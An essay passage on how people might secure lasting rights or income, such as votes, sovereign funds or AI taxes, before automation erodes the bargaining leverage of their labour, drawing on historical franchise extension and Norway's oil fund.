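People may have considerable leverage during the lag and very little afterwards, so it matters whether they can use it to win something permanent. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) describes a historical precedent. In the 19th century, Western elites faced the threat of revolution and could have bought peace by giving money to the poor. But *A Theory of Political Transitions*, also by Acemoglu and Robinson, explains that such threats often pass, and the payments could then stop. Giving poor people the vote was a more credible promise because it changed who would decide on future taxes.

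AI raises a similar problem. Suppose an economy produces 100 units and workers receive 40. Robots would raise output to 1,000. If the workers accepted 80, the owners would get 920 instead of 60. But once the robots are running, the owners could pay the workers only 5. Workers who expect this will block the robots if they can, leaving both sides worse off than under the deal. Mohseni finds the same result for a bargain between people and AI, and concludes that a binding promise is most likely to work if people obtain it while they can still stop the transition.

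The 19th-century precedent is encouraging about winning rights but less so about keeping them. After workers got the vote, their countries still needed them in factories and armies, so taking it away would have been dangerous. Robots could remove that danger by replacing them. Garfinkel (2021) argues in *Is democracy a fad?* that automation could reverse the recent spread of democracy by making labour less valuable and giving elites less reason to accept it. Drago and Laine point out that a government that makes concessions under threat of revolt can later return to repression.

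Norway is a more hopeful case. It was already a stable democracy with little corruption when it discovered oil, and its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine also cite research finding that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with fairly strong democracies did not. This suggests that good institutions can survive a large source of income that needs few workers. Norway is only a partial test, though, because it still needs its people as taxpayers, soldiers and nurses.

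A similar fund could give everyone a share in AI companies, so that people would still have an income when nobody needed their work. *Position* argues that governments should pass taxes on AI before they lose the incentive. But a share or a tax would help people only if someone enforced the law. Mohseni notes that if people have lost their leverage, the enforcer may be an AI, and people would then depend on whether it cared about them. If human officials controlled that AI, people would depend on the officials instead.

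People could secure more if the lag were longer. Binder's four-year build-out would allow about one national election in many countries, while Lee's dates would allow about ten. If a country put 2% of its present annual income each year into a fund that earned 5%, the fund would hold about 9% of that annual income after four years and about two and a half times that income after forty.
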